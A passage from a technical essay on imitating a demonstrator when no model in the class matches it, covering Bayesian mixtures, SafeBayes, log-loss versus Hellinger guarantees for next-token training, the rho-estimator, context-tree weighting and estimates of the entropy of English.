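This doesn't contradict the regret bound, which limits the mixture's log loss, not its error rate. Grünwald and Langford also show that the bound implies a limit on mistakes. If the best classifier is wrong on 2% of examples, the Bayesian one's long-run average error rate can't exceed about 14%. They also show that the failure is avoidable, because a simple learner that picks the classifier with the lowest guaranteed limit on its error rate does converge to the best rate in the class.

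### Raising the likelihood to a power

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to make the posterior learn more slowly:

posterior weight of M ∝ prior weight of M · M(x)^η, with η between 0 and 1.

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting η = 0 leaves the weights unchanged. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it takes a model drawn at random from the posterior given the earlier observations, computes that model's expected log loss on the next observation, and adds up these losses over the whole data set. It then picks the value with the lowest total. In the main experiment, the chosen η was usually close to 0.4.

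Scoring the drawn model is essential here. Choosing η by the mixture's ordinary log loss tends to give values near 1, because averaging poor models reduces that loss most there. Cross-validation with log loss also fails badly.

With SafeBayes, the regression needs about twice as many observations to reach a given squared error as it does in the control experiment, which is what one would hope for when half the observations are easy points that add no information. In the control experiment, SafeBayes does only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian averaging. The supporting theory is weaker than the experimental results. An earlier theorem of Grünwald's shows convergence to the best member, but only for a time-averaged posterior and for classes in which the ratio of any two members' densities stays below a fixed bound, a condition that bell curves do not meet.

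The remedy brings the mixture's predictions back close to those of the best member, but the best member of this class is still a poor imitation. Its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.16 everywhere, while the source's answers are always exactly zero at easy points and have a standard deviation of 0.22 elsewhere. A smaller η doesn't solve the problem with the two coins either. The odds become 2 to the power η(h − t), so with η = 0.4 a lead of 25 heads gives odds of about a thousand to one instead of 30 million to one. The weights diverge more slowly, but each coin is still 85 bits from the person over 1,000 calls.

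### Weights chosen for the combined forecast

Stacking, which kept the two coins' weights close to one half, chooses weights to improve the mixture's forecast rather than to find a good single model. It averages the models' densities for each observation separately and scores those averages. Bayesian updating instead multiplies each model's densities over the whole run before averaging, so one very bad prediction can eliminate a model.

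Two models in the regression class both have the true coefficients, but one has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the other a variance of 1/20. The narrow model predicts easy points very well and all others very badly. A single noisy response that misses its prediction by 0.2 adds more than 28,000 bits to its loss, so Bayesian updating almost immediately reduces its weight to nearly zero. Stacking would give each model about half the weight, because each predicts better on half the observations. The resulting mixture has an expected loss about 2.8 bits per observation lower than that of the best single model in the class.

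The stacked forecast still differs from the source because its weights do not depend on the inputs. An imitator that sampled from it afresh each time would use the wide model at half of the easy points, where the source always outputs zero.

### Competing with a class on any source

So far the mixture has at least matched the members of its class in log loss, but for very large classes it can fail to do so. Ryabko (2010) compares two tasks in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*. The realizable task is to predict well whenever the source belongs to the class, and the non-realizable task is to do at least as well as every member on any source. He shows that whether these are the same problem depends on how one measures success.

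Under total variation distance, taken at each step over all future events, a predictor that solves either task also solves the other. This is because the distance always converges to either 0 or 1. A member either predicts the source completely in the long run or fails as badly as possible, so a predictor never has to match a partial success. If any predictor solves the tasks, some mixture of countably many members does too.

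This standard is too strict for most purposes, because no predictor meets it even for the class of coins of every possible bias. Each bias gives probability 1 to a different long-run frequency of heads, and no predictor can give positive probability to uncountably many mutually exclusive events.

The other measure is average KL divergence, the expected divergence over n choices divided by n. To do well by this measure, a predictor needs only one-step predictions that are good on average. The two tasks differ by this measure. Consider a class with one member for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Each member follows its sequence with growing reliability but eventually departs from it and then tosses a fair coin forever. Always predicting one half works well for every member, since they all end in coin tosses. But if the source is a person who never departs from one of the sequences, the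 matching member predicts that person almost perfectly. No single predictor can do that for every sequence, since for each predictor there is a sequence on which its log loss is at least 1 bit per choice.

Ryabko proves that competing on any source is possible for processes with finite memory, in which the next choice depends on a limited number of previous ones. A mixture over those with rational probabilities achieves it. Competing on any source is impossible for all stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, although there is a predictor that works whenever the source is stationary. His proof again uses scripts. Each member follows a script but has a one-in-three chance of restarting it at every step. If the source follows the same script without restarting, this member loses log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, per choice, while any single predictor loses at least 1 bit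 per choice on some script.

An intermediate task is to predict well whenever some member of the class does, even if the source is outside it. This is the conditional reading of the regret bound. Ryabko proves that if any predictor can do this for a given class, then some mixture of countably many members can too, although the result holds only in the limit of long runs.

He conjectured that the same is not true of competing on any source. He later proved this using the very large classes described earlier, on which every mixture's regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, notes that such a class must be uncountable and that there is no general test for whether a given class has this problem.

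### Enlarging the class and what it costs

Mixtures have a much stronger guarantee when the source is in the class. Ryabko proves that for any class and any rival predictor, there is a mixture whose expected loss over n choices exceeds the rival's by at most about 8·log₂ n bits on every source in the class. For 1,000 choices, that is around 80 bits, apart from smaller terms. Mixtures therefore achieve the best possible worst-case average loss, with no conditions on the class. Because of this contrast, he advises enlarging the class until it includes the source.

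The modeller can follow the advice without understanding everything the person does. Ryabko proposes letting the unexplained part of the behaviour be completely arbitrary, and gives the example of a process that is predictable only after certain events, such as rain. The class then contains the source because it allows every possibility for the unexplained part.

The drawback is an error that may never go away. Suppose a person's choice between coffee and tea follows a known pattern on weekdays, and the modeller allows any sequence at weekends. In the worst case, no predictor can do better at weekends than to give each drink a probability of one half. The regret is then up to 1 bit on each weekend day, or about 0.29 bits per day averaged over the week. An imitator built on that prediction would choose its weekend drink by tossing a coin, even if the person always drank tea.

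## Next-token training when no model matches the demonstrator

None of the coffee, coin or regression models behaved like its demonstrator. But even if the class contains a model that copies the person almost exactly, training on log loss can discard it and keep a model that behaves nothing like the person. A learner that predicts about as well as every model in the class is therefore not guaranteed to be a good imitator.

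### A near-copy that log loss rejects

A person steers a cart through 20 junctions and at each one goes left, goes right or stops. In 999 of 1,000 trajectories, the person follows the same route to the end, and in the other one follows it to the last junction, then stops and asks for help. The model class contains two models with equal prior weight. Model A follows the route every time and assigns zero probability to stopping. Model B assigns probability 1/3 to each of left, right and stop at every junction, so it completes the route about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

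Model A's total variation distance from the person is 0.001, and model B's is almost 1, the maximum. But 10,000 trajectories contain about 10 stops on average, and the chance that they contain none is about 1 in 22,000. A single stop makes A's log loss infinite. B's log loss is 31.7 bits on every trajectory, or about 317,000 bits in total. This is far above the person's entropy of 114 bits, but it is finite, so a learner that picks the member with the lowest log loss picks B.

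A Bayesian mixture also ends up with all its weight on B. After one completed route, it gives B a weight of about one in 3.5 billion and imitates the person almost perfectly. The first stop reduces A's weight to exactly zero, and from then on the mixture predicts and acts as B does. Its regret against B is exactly 1 bit over all 10,000 trajectories, so the regret bound holds even though the mixture no longer imitates the person well. Raising the likelihood to a power, as SafeBayes does, doesn't help here because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

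The cause is the way KL divergence treats rare events. If the person does something with probability p and a model gives it probability q, that event contributes p·log₂(p/q) to the divergence. However small p is, this grows without limit as q approaches zero. In KL divergence, A is therefore infinitely far from the person and B is the closest member. The regret bound implies that a member close to the person in KL divergence brings the mixture close too, but a member close only in behaviour may have no such effect. The penalty is also lopsided, since a model that, in one trajectory out of 1,000, adds an act the person never takes loses only about 0.0014 bits per trajectory.

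Model A would avoid rejection if it gave stopping even a one-in-a-million probability at each junction. The 10 stops would then add about 200 bits to its log loss, far less than B's 317,000. In longer trajectories, however, selecting models by log loss can reject a good model even if it gives every action some probability, because moderate penalties at many steps add up.

### Hellinger distance and the guarantee under realizability

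Language models learn by next-token training, which adjusts a network to reduce its log loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat this as a special case of imitation, with tokens as actions and a text as a trajectory. They measure the quality of an imitation by the Hellinger distance, whose square is

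D_H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

summed over all trajectories x. The squared distance is 0 if P and Q are the same and 2 if they never produce the same trajectory. An event that Q rules out contributes only its own probability under P, so the squared distance from the person is about 0.001 for model A and almost 2 for model B.

The Hellinger distance D_H is never smaller than the total variation distance, so under any rule that scores each trajectory between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score is at most D_H below the person's.

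For the realizable case, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a strong guarantee. Suppose a learner sees n trajectories and picks the member with the lowest log loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D_H²(imitator, demonstrator) ≤ 2·ln(number of members/δ)/n.

For 1,000 members, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.01, the right side is about 0.0023, so the imitator's average score is within 0.05 of the person's. Trajectory length doesn't appear in the bound.

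In earlier theory, the limit on total lost reward grew with the square of the trajectory's length, because an imitator that makes one mistake may reach a situation the person never faced and do badly from then on. Longer trajectories give it more chances to make that mistake and more steps on which to lose reward afterwards. For demonstrators who always act the same way in a given situation, Foster and colleagues reduce the limit to one that grows in proportion to the length, even when the imitator learns only from recordings. For demonstrators who choose at random, they show that growth with the square is sometimes unavoidable.

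They also tested the prediction in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, using trained networks rather than people as demonstrators. With total reward scaled to the same range, the imitator's shortfall stayed level or fell slightly as trajectories got longer.

The guarantee requires that the same model apply at every step and that some model in the class match the demonstrator (realizability). If the learner may choose a separate model for each step, the logarithm of the class's size grows with the length of the sequence, and so does the bound. Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of misspecification, where no model in the class matches the demonstrator, to others.

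The guarantee for Bayesian mixtures under realizability doesn't depend on the length of the trajectories either.

### How penalties add up over a long trajectory

Without realizability, the most a learner can hope for is to do nearly as well as the closest member. Rohatgi and colleagues express this as

D_H²(imitator, demonstrator) ≤ C · D_H²(closest member, demonstrator) + statistical error,

where the statistical error goes to zero as the number of trajectories grows. They call C the approximation factor. For log-loss training, they prove that C is at most of order

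H · ln W / δ,

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. W is a limit on how badly any member can underestimate the person. At every step, each member must give each action at least 1/W of the probability that the person gives it. Model A meets this condition for no finite W.

With H = 1,000, W = 100 and δ = 0.1, the factor is about 46,000, ignoring constants. The squared distance can't exceed 2, so the guarantee is informative only if the closest member has a squared distance below about 0.00004.

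The factor H·ln W arises because log loss adds up over all H steps of a trajectory, while the Hellinger distance counts the trajectory only once. At each step, the closest member's log loss can exceed that of the demonstrator's own distribution by at most ln W, so the excess can reach H·ln W on a trajectory that the member predicts badly throughout.

Rohatgi and colleagues give a two-model example in which the factor is this large, even with unlimited data. The example can be illustrated with a clerk who fills in forms with 100 boxes. The clerk leaves every box blank for legal requests, which make up 0.1% of the work, and ticks every box for all other requests, including billing requests, which make up 46.05%. The "legal-error" model copies the clerk except on legal requests, where it leaves each box blank with probability 1%. The "billing-error" model copies the clerk except on billing requests,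 where it leaves the first box blank with probability 20%.

| | Legal-error model | Billing-error model |
|---|---|---|
| Forms filled in wrongly | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the clerk | 0.002 | 0.097 |
| Expected log loss over 10,000 forms, in bits | 6,644 | 1,482 |

The legal-error model loses 664 bits on each legal request, because it assigns too little probability to what the clerk enters in each of the 100 boxes. The billing-error model loses only about a third of a bit on each billing request. Log-loss training therefore picks the billing-error model, which makes 92 times as many mistakes. A Bayesian mixture that starts with equal weights on the two models also shifts almost all its weight to the billing-error model, but its regret is at most 1 bit.

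The example becomes worse if the legal-error model gives each correct blank a probability of 0.005% instead of 1%. Billing requests can then make up 99% of the work, and the billing-error model still has the lower log loss. It now gets about 20% of forms wrong, while the legal-error model still gets 0.1% wrong. By making the legal requests rarer and the legal-error model's probabilities for them smaller, Rohatgi and colleagues show that log loss has no finite approximation factor without a limit on W.

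The factor includes 1/δ because a very rare kind of trajectory can happen to appear in the data, and its penalty can then outweigh everything else. In one constructed case, this ruins the imitation with probability at least δ, even though the closest member's squared distance is only about δ/(H·ln W).

Log loss does have a guarantee that doesn't depend on H if "close" is defined more strictly. Rohatgi and colleagues report a result by Foster and colleagues that measures closeness by the chi-squared divergence from the person to a model, which is the average of P(x)/M(x) over the person's trajectories, minus 1. Up to constants, the imitator's squared Hellinger distance from the person is at most the smallest such divergence in the class plus the statistical error.

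The result is consistent with the clerk example because chi-squared divergence penalises underestimates even more heavily than KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence from the clerk is about 0.12 for the billing-error model and about 10¹⁹⁷ for the legal-error model. The theorem guarantees an imitation close to the clerk only when some model in the class never badly underestimates the clerk's probabilities, and a model that is right on 99.9% of forms may not meet that condition.

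### Limiting the influence of each trajectory

The information needed to choose the better model is in the data, as another method shows. The rho-estimator, which Baraud and Birgé developed in statistics, compares every candidate model with every rival. On each trajectory it computes r, the rival's probability for the trajectory divided by the candidate's, and records

(√r − 1)/(√r + 1).

This number lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value counts against the candidate. The method sums it over the data and picks the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. In the cart example, about 9,990 trajectories each add almost −1 to model A's total and about 10 each add +1, so the method picks A by a wide margin. In the clerk example, 10 legal requests add 10 to the legal-error model's total, but 4,605 billing requests subtract 257, so the method picks that model too.

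Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the rho-estimator's approximation factor is a constant that doesn't depend on trajectory length and requires no limit on W. The constant in their proof is 68, so if the closest model in the class has a squared distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator, the imitator's squared distance is guaranteed to be at most 0.068 plus statistical error.

The rho-estimator is impractical for a model class as large as a neural network's. Log loss is a sum over separate steps, which a training program can reduce gradually. The rho-estimator requires the product of all the ratios in a trajectory, and a simultaneous search for the best candidate and that candidate's strongest rival. It is practical for choosing among a few models. Rohatgi and colleagues remove the 1/δ by training several models on separate parts of the data, then using the rho-estimator on the remaining data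 to choose among them.

One can remove the limit on W by blending a little of the demonstrator's own probability for each action into every model before computing the log loss. This requires knowing those probabilities. A developer who trains a small language model to copy a larger one can read them from the larger model, but a human demonstrator reveals only the actions they chose.

Neither change removes the factor H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that chooses its model one step at a time can avoid this factor in general. In their theorem, the learner knows exactly how the demonstrator behaves up to the current step, as if it had unlimited data. It must fix its model for that step before considering later ones, and the combined model must belong to the class. For some class, every such learner has an expected squared distance from some demonstrator that is at least of order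 H times the squared distance of the closest model in the class.

This theorem is weaker evidence of a practical problem than the clerk example. In its construction, the closest member's squared distance is 2⁻ᴴ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 steps, and even a hundred times that would be far too small to notice. The paper points out this limitation and calls for a stronger construction. The clerk example involves obvious errors, but it concerns only log loss.

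The theorem also doesn't apply to Bayesian mixtures. It requires the learner to output a member of the class, because otherwise the learner could return the demonstrator's behaviour, which it already knows. A mixture averages the members' predictions, and the result usually doesn't match any single member. Leaving the class can help a lot. For example, a learner that used the billing-error model for legal requests and the legal-error model for all others would match the clerk exactly. A Bayesian mixture doesn't combine the models this way, because it gives each one a single weight based on its whole record. The cart and clerk examples show that mixtures can fail badly, but the best factor that some mixture could achieve for a given class is still an open question.

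A separate result about computing time does cover learners that leave the class. It uses models that score each possible next token by a weighted sum of fixed features and convert the scores to probabilities. Log-loss training is fast for these models, and with the rho-estimator as a final check it achieves a factor proportional to H, provided the scores stay within fixed limits. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a fast algorithm with a constant factor, or one that grows much more slowly than H, would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard: finding a hidden subset of bits from noisy reports of whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. If they are right that it is hard, no mixture that a computer can sample from quickly can have such a factor for all these models.

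The result does not rule out moderate improvement, such as a factor of √H. For two-token vocabularies, the paper gives an algorithm that learns in blocks of K steps and achieves a factor of about H/K. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed K but rises steeply as K increases.

All these guarantees compare distributions over whole trajectories, a demanding standard when the trajectories are long. Over a run of 1,000 calls, the squared Hellinger distance between the heads-leaning coin model and the person who calls at random is almost exactly 2, the maximum, so the guarantees are uninformative there whatever their approximation factor. Rohatgi and colleagues ask whether another notion of misspecification would suit language models better.

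### Tests on short stretches of text

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use a weaker standard and reach a more favourable conclusion without assuming realizability. They ask whether a limited test can distinguish a model's text from real text. Each test, called a distinguisher, takes the beginning of a document and the k tokens that follow, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents.

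The coin mixture fails a test of this kind even with k = 1. One such test checks whether the next call matches the side that has come up more often so far. Half of the person's calls match, compared with nearly two thirds of the mixture's. Over 1,000 calls, the advantage averages about 0.15.

Cao and Vempala prove their result for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running memory. For any k and any tolerance ε, minimising next-token loss over networks of a suitable size gives a model that no test of size up to ℓ can detect with an advantage above ε. The required network size grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ and doesn't depend on document length.

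The proof turns any successful test into a better model:

1. If a test has an advantage α, making the continuations that it flags less likely reduces the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token.
2. A slightly larger network can contain both the old network and the test, so it can achieve this lower loss.
3. If moving to the next network size reduces the lowest possible loss by less than ε²/(4k), no test of the chosen size can have an advantage above ε.
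4. The loss starts at a fixed value and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of size increases can bring a larger reduction. A size drawn at random from a range ten times as long avoids these with probability at least 0.9.

Nobody has to know or find the tests, because minimising the loss already takes account of them.

This doesn't contradict the cart and clerk examples, whose classes contain only two models and can't grow. A simple test would detect model B, which leaves the route at two junctions out of three. A class of networks could incorporate that test into a model with lower loss. Instead of realizability, the theorem assumes that the class can keep growing to include every relevant test.

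Several of its conditions are hard to meet for an imitator that acts. Training must reach the lowest loss that a network of the given size can achieve. That loss is averaged over the true distribution, and the result does not cover how much data a learner needs. The network may also need running time exponential in k. Cao and Vempala illustrate why with documents that list the prime factors of large numbers. A small test can check a list of factors quickly, but a model has to find them.

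The tests also start from real documents, so the theorem covers the first k tokens after text the demonstrator wrote. An imitator running unattended soon continues from its own earlier actions, which may be unlike anything the demonstrator did.

The tests can also miss rare events. A network that copied the cart driver except that it never stopped to ask for help would give any test an advantage of at most 0.001, so it would pass at a tolerance of 0.01. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 multiplies the network size in the theorem by 10,000.

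### Demonstrators that the learner cannot copy

In robotics, enlarging the network may not help because the obstacle is physical. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can't recognise the hand gestures drivers respond to at a junction. A humanoid robot has different proportions from the person it copies, and wear makes even two robots of the same model move differently. The paper separates the resulting error into parts due to imperfect optimisation, too few demonstrations and misspecification. Neither a better algorithm nor more computing power can reduce the misspecification error, which plays the same role as the approximation gap.

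When no model matches the demonstrator, the learner has to make some mistakes, and copying single actions well may not prevent the serious ones. A robot may be able to do the second half of a backflip but not the first. It may move a peg close to a hole exactly as a person does, then fail to insert it because it lacks a sense of touch.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that the learner must interact with its environment to find out which mistakes are costly. They first show that if the learner already knows where each candidate policy would lead, it can select one by running a tournament between them. The selected policy's shortfall in reward is at most three times the effective length of the task multiplied by the closest candidate's distance from the demonstrator, plus statistical error. This distance compares how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the two policies.

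The practical method learns a reward that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, then trains the learner to earn that reward. Starting practice from situations in the demonstrations saves time, but the learner may be unable to reach some of them. Adding situations that a good policy within the learner's abilities would visit provably helps, and it also helped in simulated control tasks.

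This need for practice does not contradict the rho-estimator's constant factor, which it achieves using recordings alone. Suppose a person crosses a gap on a tightrope and the robot lacks the balance to follow. One candidate policy steps onto the rope and falls, while another takes a longer way round. Both produce trajectories that the person never would, so both are at the maximum Hellinger distance from the person's behaviour, and a constant factor guarantees nothing about either. Log loss may even favour the policy that falls, because its first steps match the person's. Trying both policies would show which one falls, although interaction has safety risks of its own, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge.

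## A finite-memory mixture predicting English text

The theorems on next-token training do not establish how far any particular predictor is from the people whose writing it learned. We can estimate this distance for context-tree weighting, a data compression method. It is a Bayesian mixture of an enormous number of models, yet a computer can calculate its predictions exactly, and its regret bound has no unknown constants. On English text, the bound is about a thousandth of a bit per character, while the mixture's divergence from the writers appears to be hundreds of times larger.

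### How the mixture works

Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, work with sequences of 0s and 1s. English text can be written this way because computers store an ordinary character as eight bits. Each member of the model class is a tree whose leaves are contexts, which are possible endings of the sequence so far. Each leaf has its own probability that the next bit is 1. In one of their examples, this probability is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. No context can be longer than a fixed depth D, so every member has a finite memory of at most D bits.

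The method has to learn both the tree and the probabilities at its leaves. For the probabilities it uses a relative of Laplace's rule, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) rule. If a 0 has followed a context a times and a 1 has followed it b times, the next bit is 1 with probability

(b + ½)/(a + b + 1).

Like Laplace's rule, this is a mixture of all possible coins, but with more prior weight on biases near 0 and 1.

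To average over trees, the method keeps these counts for every context up to depth D and calculates a weighted probability for each context s:

weighted(s) = ½ · KT(s) + ½ · weighted(0s) · weighted(1s)

KT(s) is the probability that the KT rule gives to all the bits that followed s, and 0s and 1s are the two contexts that extend s one bit further into the past. The first term treats all the bits that followed s alike, and the second separates them by the bit before s. Contexts at depth D are not split further, so the weighted probability there is KT(s). The weighted probability of the empty context is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

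Expanding the formula gives every tree of depth up to D exactly once. A tree's prior weight is 1/2ᶜ, where c is the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to describe where it splits. For a tree with L leaves, c is at most 2L − 1. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) describes this weighting as an "Ockham-like penalty" on large trees. There are 677 trees of depth up to 4 and about 2 × 10⁴⁵ of depth up to 8, but each new bit changes the values at only D + 1 contexts.

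### The regret bound in numbers

For any sequence of n bits and any tree with L leaves, where n is at least L, Willems and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ c + L · (½ · log₂(n/L) + 1).

The first term is the three-line bound applied to the tree, and the second is the added log loss from having to learn its L probabilities. The comparison member can have any probabilities at its leaves, including the ones that fit the sequence best in hindsight.

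Their small example uses a depth limit of 3 and the sequence 0110100, preceded by bits ending in 010. The three-leaf tree described above has a log loss of 7.4 bits on this sequence, and the mixture has a log loss of 8.4 bits. The regret is about 1 bit, well below the bound of 9.8 bits.

For 100 million characters, or 800 million bits, and any tree with 10,000 leaves, the tree adds at most 19,999 bits to the regret. Its probabilities add at most 10,000 · (½ · log₂ 80,000 + 1), or about 91,400 bits. The total is at most about 111,400 bits, or 0.0011 bits per character.

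The limit is larger for more detailed trees. With a million leaves, it is about 0.08 bits per character. A tree that distinguishes every possible run of three characters has nearly 17 million leaves, and its limit is close to 1 bit per character. However, most of those runs never occur in English and add much less to the regret in practice.

### A lower limit on the divergence

The size of a compressed file is a convenient measure of log loss. A standard coding method can use any predictor's probabilities to compress a text into a file at most 2 bits longer than the predictor's log loss on that text. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how much they compress the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The table gives results from the benchmark's March 2026 edition, converted to bits per byte. Nearly every character in the Wikipedia text is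 one byte.

| Program | First 100 million bytes | First billion bytes |
|---|---|---|
| CTW 0.1 (context-tree weighting) | 1.89 | 1.70 |
| cmix v21 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| nncp v3.2 | 1.19 | 0.85 |

The cmix program blends the predictions of many models, and nncp is a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The ranking counts the size of the program that restores the text, so storing a copy of the text in the program would not improve its rank. Including program size in the figures would change them by about 0.05 bits at most.

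Let P be the writers' distribution and R any rival predictor. The entropy of P cancels when we subtract one expected loss from the other:

expected loss of mixture − expected loss of R = KL(P ‖ mixture) − KL(P ‖ R) ≤ KL(P ‖ mixture).

If another predictor has a lower expected loss than the mixture, the mixture's divergence is therefore at least the difference between the two losses. On the first 100 million bytes, cmix's loss is 0.72 bits per character lower than that of context-tree weighting. The total difference is about 72 million bits, roughly 650 times the regret bound for trees with 10,000 leaves.

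By the regret bound, the mixture's loss is at most 0.001 bits per character above that of any such tree, so all of these trees must also be at least 0.72 bits per character from the writers. Trees with a million leaves must be at least about 0.65 bits per character away.

These figures are estimates, because the argument is about expected losses and the benchmark has only one text. The bound also applies to the full algorithm, while CTW 0.1 ran in 144 megabytes of memory and may not have kept every context. Neither limitation is likely to explain a difference of 72 million bits. As in the regression example, another predictor almost never has a much lower log loss than the distribution that produced the data.

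Large language models suggest a larger minimum gap between the mixture and the writers. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) reported that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla compressed the billion-byte file to 8.3% of its size, or 0.66 bits per byte, not counting the size of the model. Taken at face value, this makes the gap at least 1.03 bits per character. However, a pretrained model may have seen the test text during training, a problem that *Llamazip* (2025) raises for tests of this kind. The programs that start untrained give the safer comparison, because a low loss on remembered text is weak evidence of the entropy of new text.

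More recent models do better still, though on different text. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.55 bits per byte for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for the largest Llama 3.1 model on excerpts from the Pile. The paper describes the Pile, a varied collection of documents, as harder to compress than Wikipedia.

### What the mixture would write

As with the two coins, sampling from the mixture is equivalent to drawing one member and using it throughout, so each character would depend only on the few before it. Claude Shannon published a sample like this in 1948, choosing each letter using only the two before it. It began "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS GROCID". A longer memory would produce more real words and some plausible phrases, but the text still wouldn't stay on one subject for more than a line or so. The Wikipedia file also contains markup that opens at the start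 of an article and closes at the end. A model that uses only the last six characters can't track whether that markup is still open.

English has dependencies over much longer distances. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four language models predicted the next piece of text as they saw more of the preceding text. If each character depended on at most some fixed number of earlier ones, the loss would stop falling once the model had seen that many. On web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. A hidden property of the whole document, such as its topic, could explain part of this, because more text makes the topic easier to identify, but a single context tree doesn't include such a property either.

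Greater depth would help in principle. Willems and colleagues mention a version of their method with no depth limit. Its loss per bit approaches the entropy of any source with stable long-run statistics, but only as the length of the text goes to infinity. In any finite text, each extra leaf adds several bits to the regret bound, and most contexts of even 50 characters never occur twice.

### Why an upper limit is harder

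The divergence is the mixture's expected loss minus the writers' entropy, so an upper limit on the divergence requires a lower limit on the entropy. The trivial lower limit is zero, which puts the mixture at most 1.89 bits per character from the writers of the first 100 million bytes. It is also at least 0.72 bits per character from them. Lowering the upper limit requires showing that some of the writers' choices are unpredictable for every predictor, including ones nobody has built. A better compressor can't show this, because its loss is another upper limit on the entropy.

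More data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone has N independent documents and wants a lower limit on the entropy of a document that holds with high confidence for any source whatever. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such a limit almost never exceeds

log₂(2kN²) bits,

where k sets how rare the exceptions are. At k = 100, they add about 1% to the method's own error rate. The collection of web pages that Scheibner and colleagues used draws on more than 365 million documents. With N = 365 million, the formula gives about 65 bits per document. For a page of 2,000 characters, this is 0.03 bits per character.

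This is because a sample can't rule out that every document was copied from a very long list. If all the world's writers copied their documents at random from a fixed list of 27 billion billion, a sample of 365 million would almost certainly contain no repeats, just as if every document were new. But identifying a document on that list takes only about 65 bits, however long the document is. The proof uses only how often documents repeat, not their wording. Anyone who reads the documents will rightly think the list absurd, but excluding it requires an assumption about the source. The estimates below all make assumptions of this kind.

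This difficulty does not affect upper bounds. McAllester and Stratos show that the average log loss on a sample can give meaningful upper bounds on even very large entropies.

### Guessing games

Shannon made the first well-known estimate of the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A person saw part of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. For text reduced to 26 letters and the space, he put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter given 100 letters of context.

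He got a range because guesses don't reveal probabilities. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the rest of the time. This would happen if every letter were an 80–20 choice between two options, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. It would also happen if 60% of letters were certain and the other 40% were a toss-up between two options, which gives 0.4 bits.

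The lower figure also assumes an ideal guesser, who always tries letters in their true order of probability. A less skilled person needs more guesses, which raises both figures, and the lower one may then exceed the real entropy. The lower figure also applies only to 100 letters of context. Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at about that point, but according to Scheibner and colleagues, Hilberg argued in 1990 that the same data fit a decline in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If that decline continued forever, the entropy per character would fall to zero in very long texts, and eventually all of the mixture's loss would be divergence. The language models' losses at 100 characters lie within Shannon's range. The losses keep falling as context grows, which is consistent with an eventual limit of zero, but they fall much more slowly than Hilberg's formula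 predicts.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, asked people to bet on the next letter instead. Bet sizes reveal probabilities, so the winnings measure the gambler's log loss, which was about 1.3 bits per letter. This equals the entropy only if the gamblers know the true probabilities. Otherwise it is another upper limit. Mahoney, in the online discussion *I wrote a program to filter out the junk and generate readable English*, adds that the method was so laborious that Cover and King measured only one sentence. He simulated Shannon's game with models of known entropy and concluded that the true figure was probably 0.9 to 1.1 bits, though he called this speculative. The later results for language models are well below that, but they cover different kinds of text with a larger character set.

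### Estimates from language models

A language model also has an entropy, which measures how uncertain its predictions are. Scheibner and colleagues found that for three of their four models, this entropy closely matched the actual loss when the context was long. A perfect model would show the same match, but they point out that there are other explanations. The fair-coin model of the person who almost always alternates also shows it, since its entropy and its actual loss are both exactly 1 bit per choice.

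Badger and Neligeorge try to get closer to the entropy by having one network read the whole passage and pass a short summary to a second network, which predicts the text. The total loss must include the summary. In one of their early versions, the prediction loss was 0.3 per token in natural-logarithm units, but the summary added 5.54, for a total of 5.84. An ordinary language model trained with the same computing power had a loss of 2.6. Their later designs are more efficient, but the total is still the length of a description of the text, so it can approach the entropy only from above.

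Another approach is to extrapolate. As developers train larger models on more data, the loss falls along a smooth curve that seems to flatten towards a constant. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan and colleagues (2020) fitted such curves for images, video, mathematics problems and other data, and proposed reading the constant as the entropy of the data and the rest of the loss as the model's KL divergence. If so, the curve gives an upper limit on that divergence, which compression cannot give.

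For text, the best-known fit is by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. With N parameters and D tokens of training data,

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

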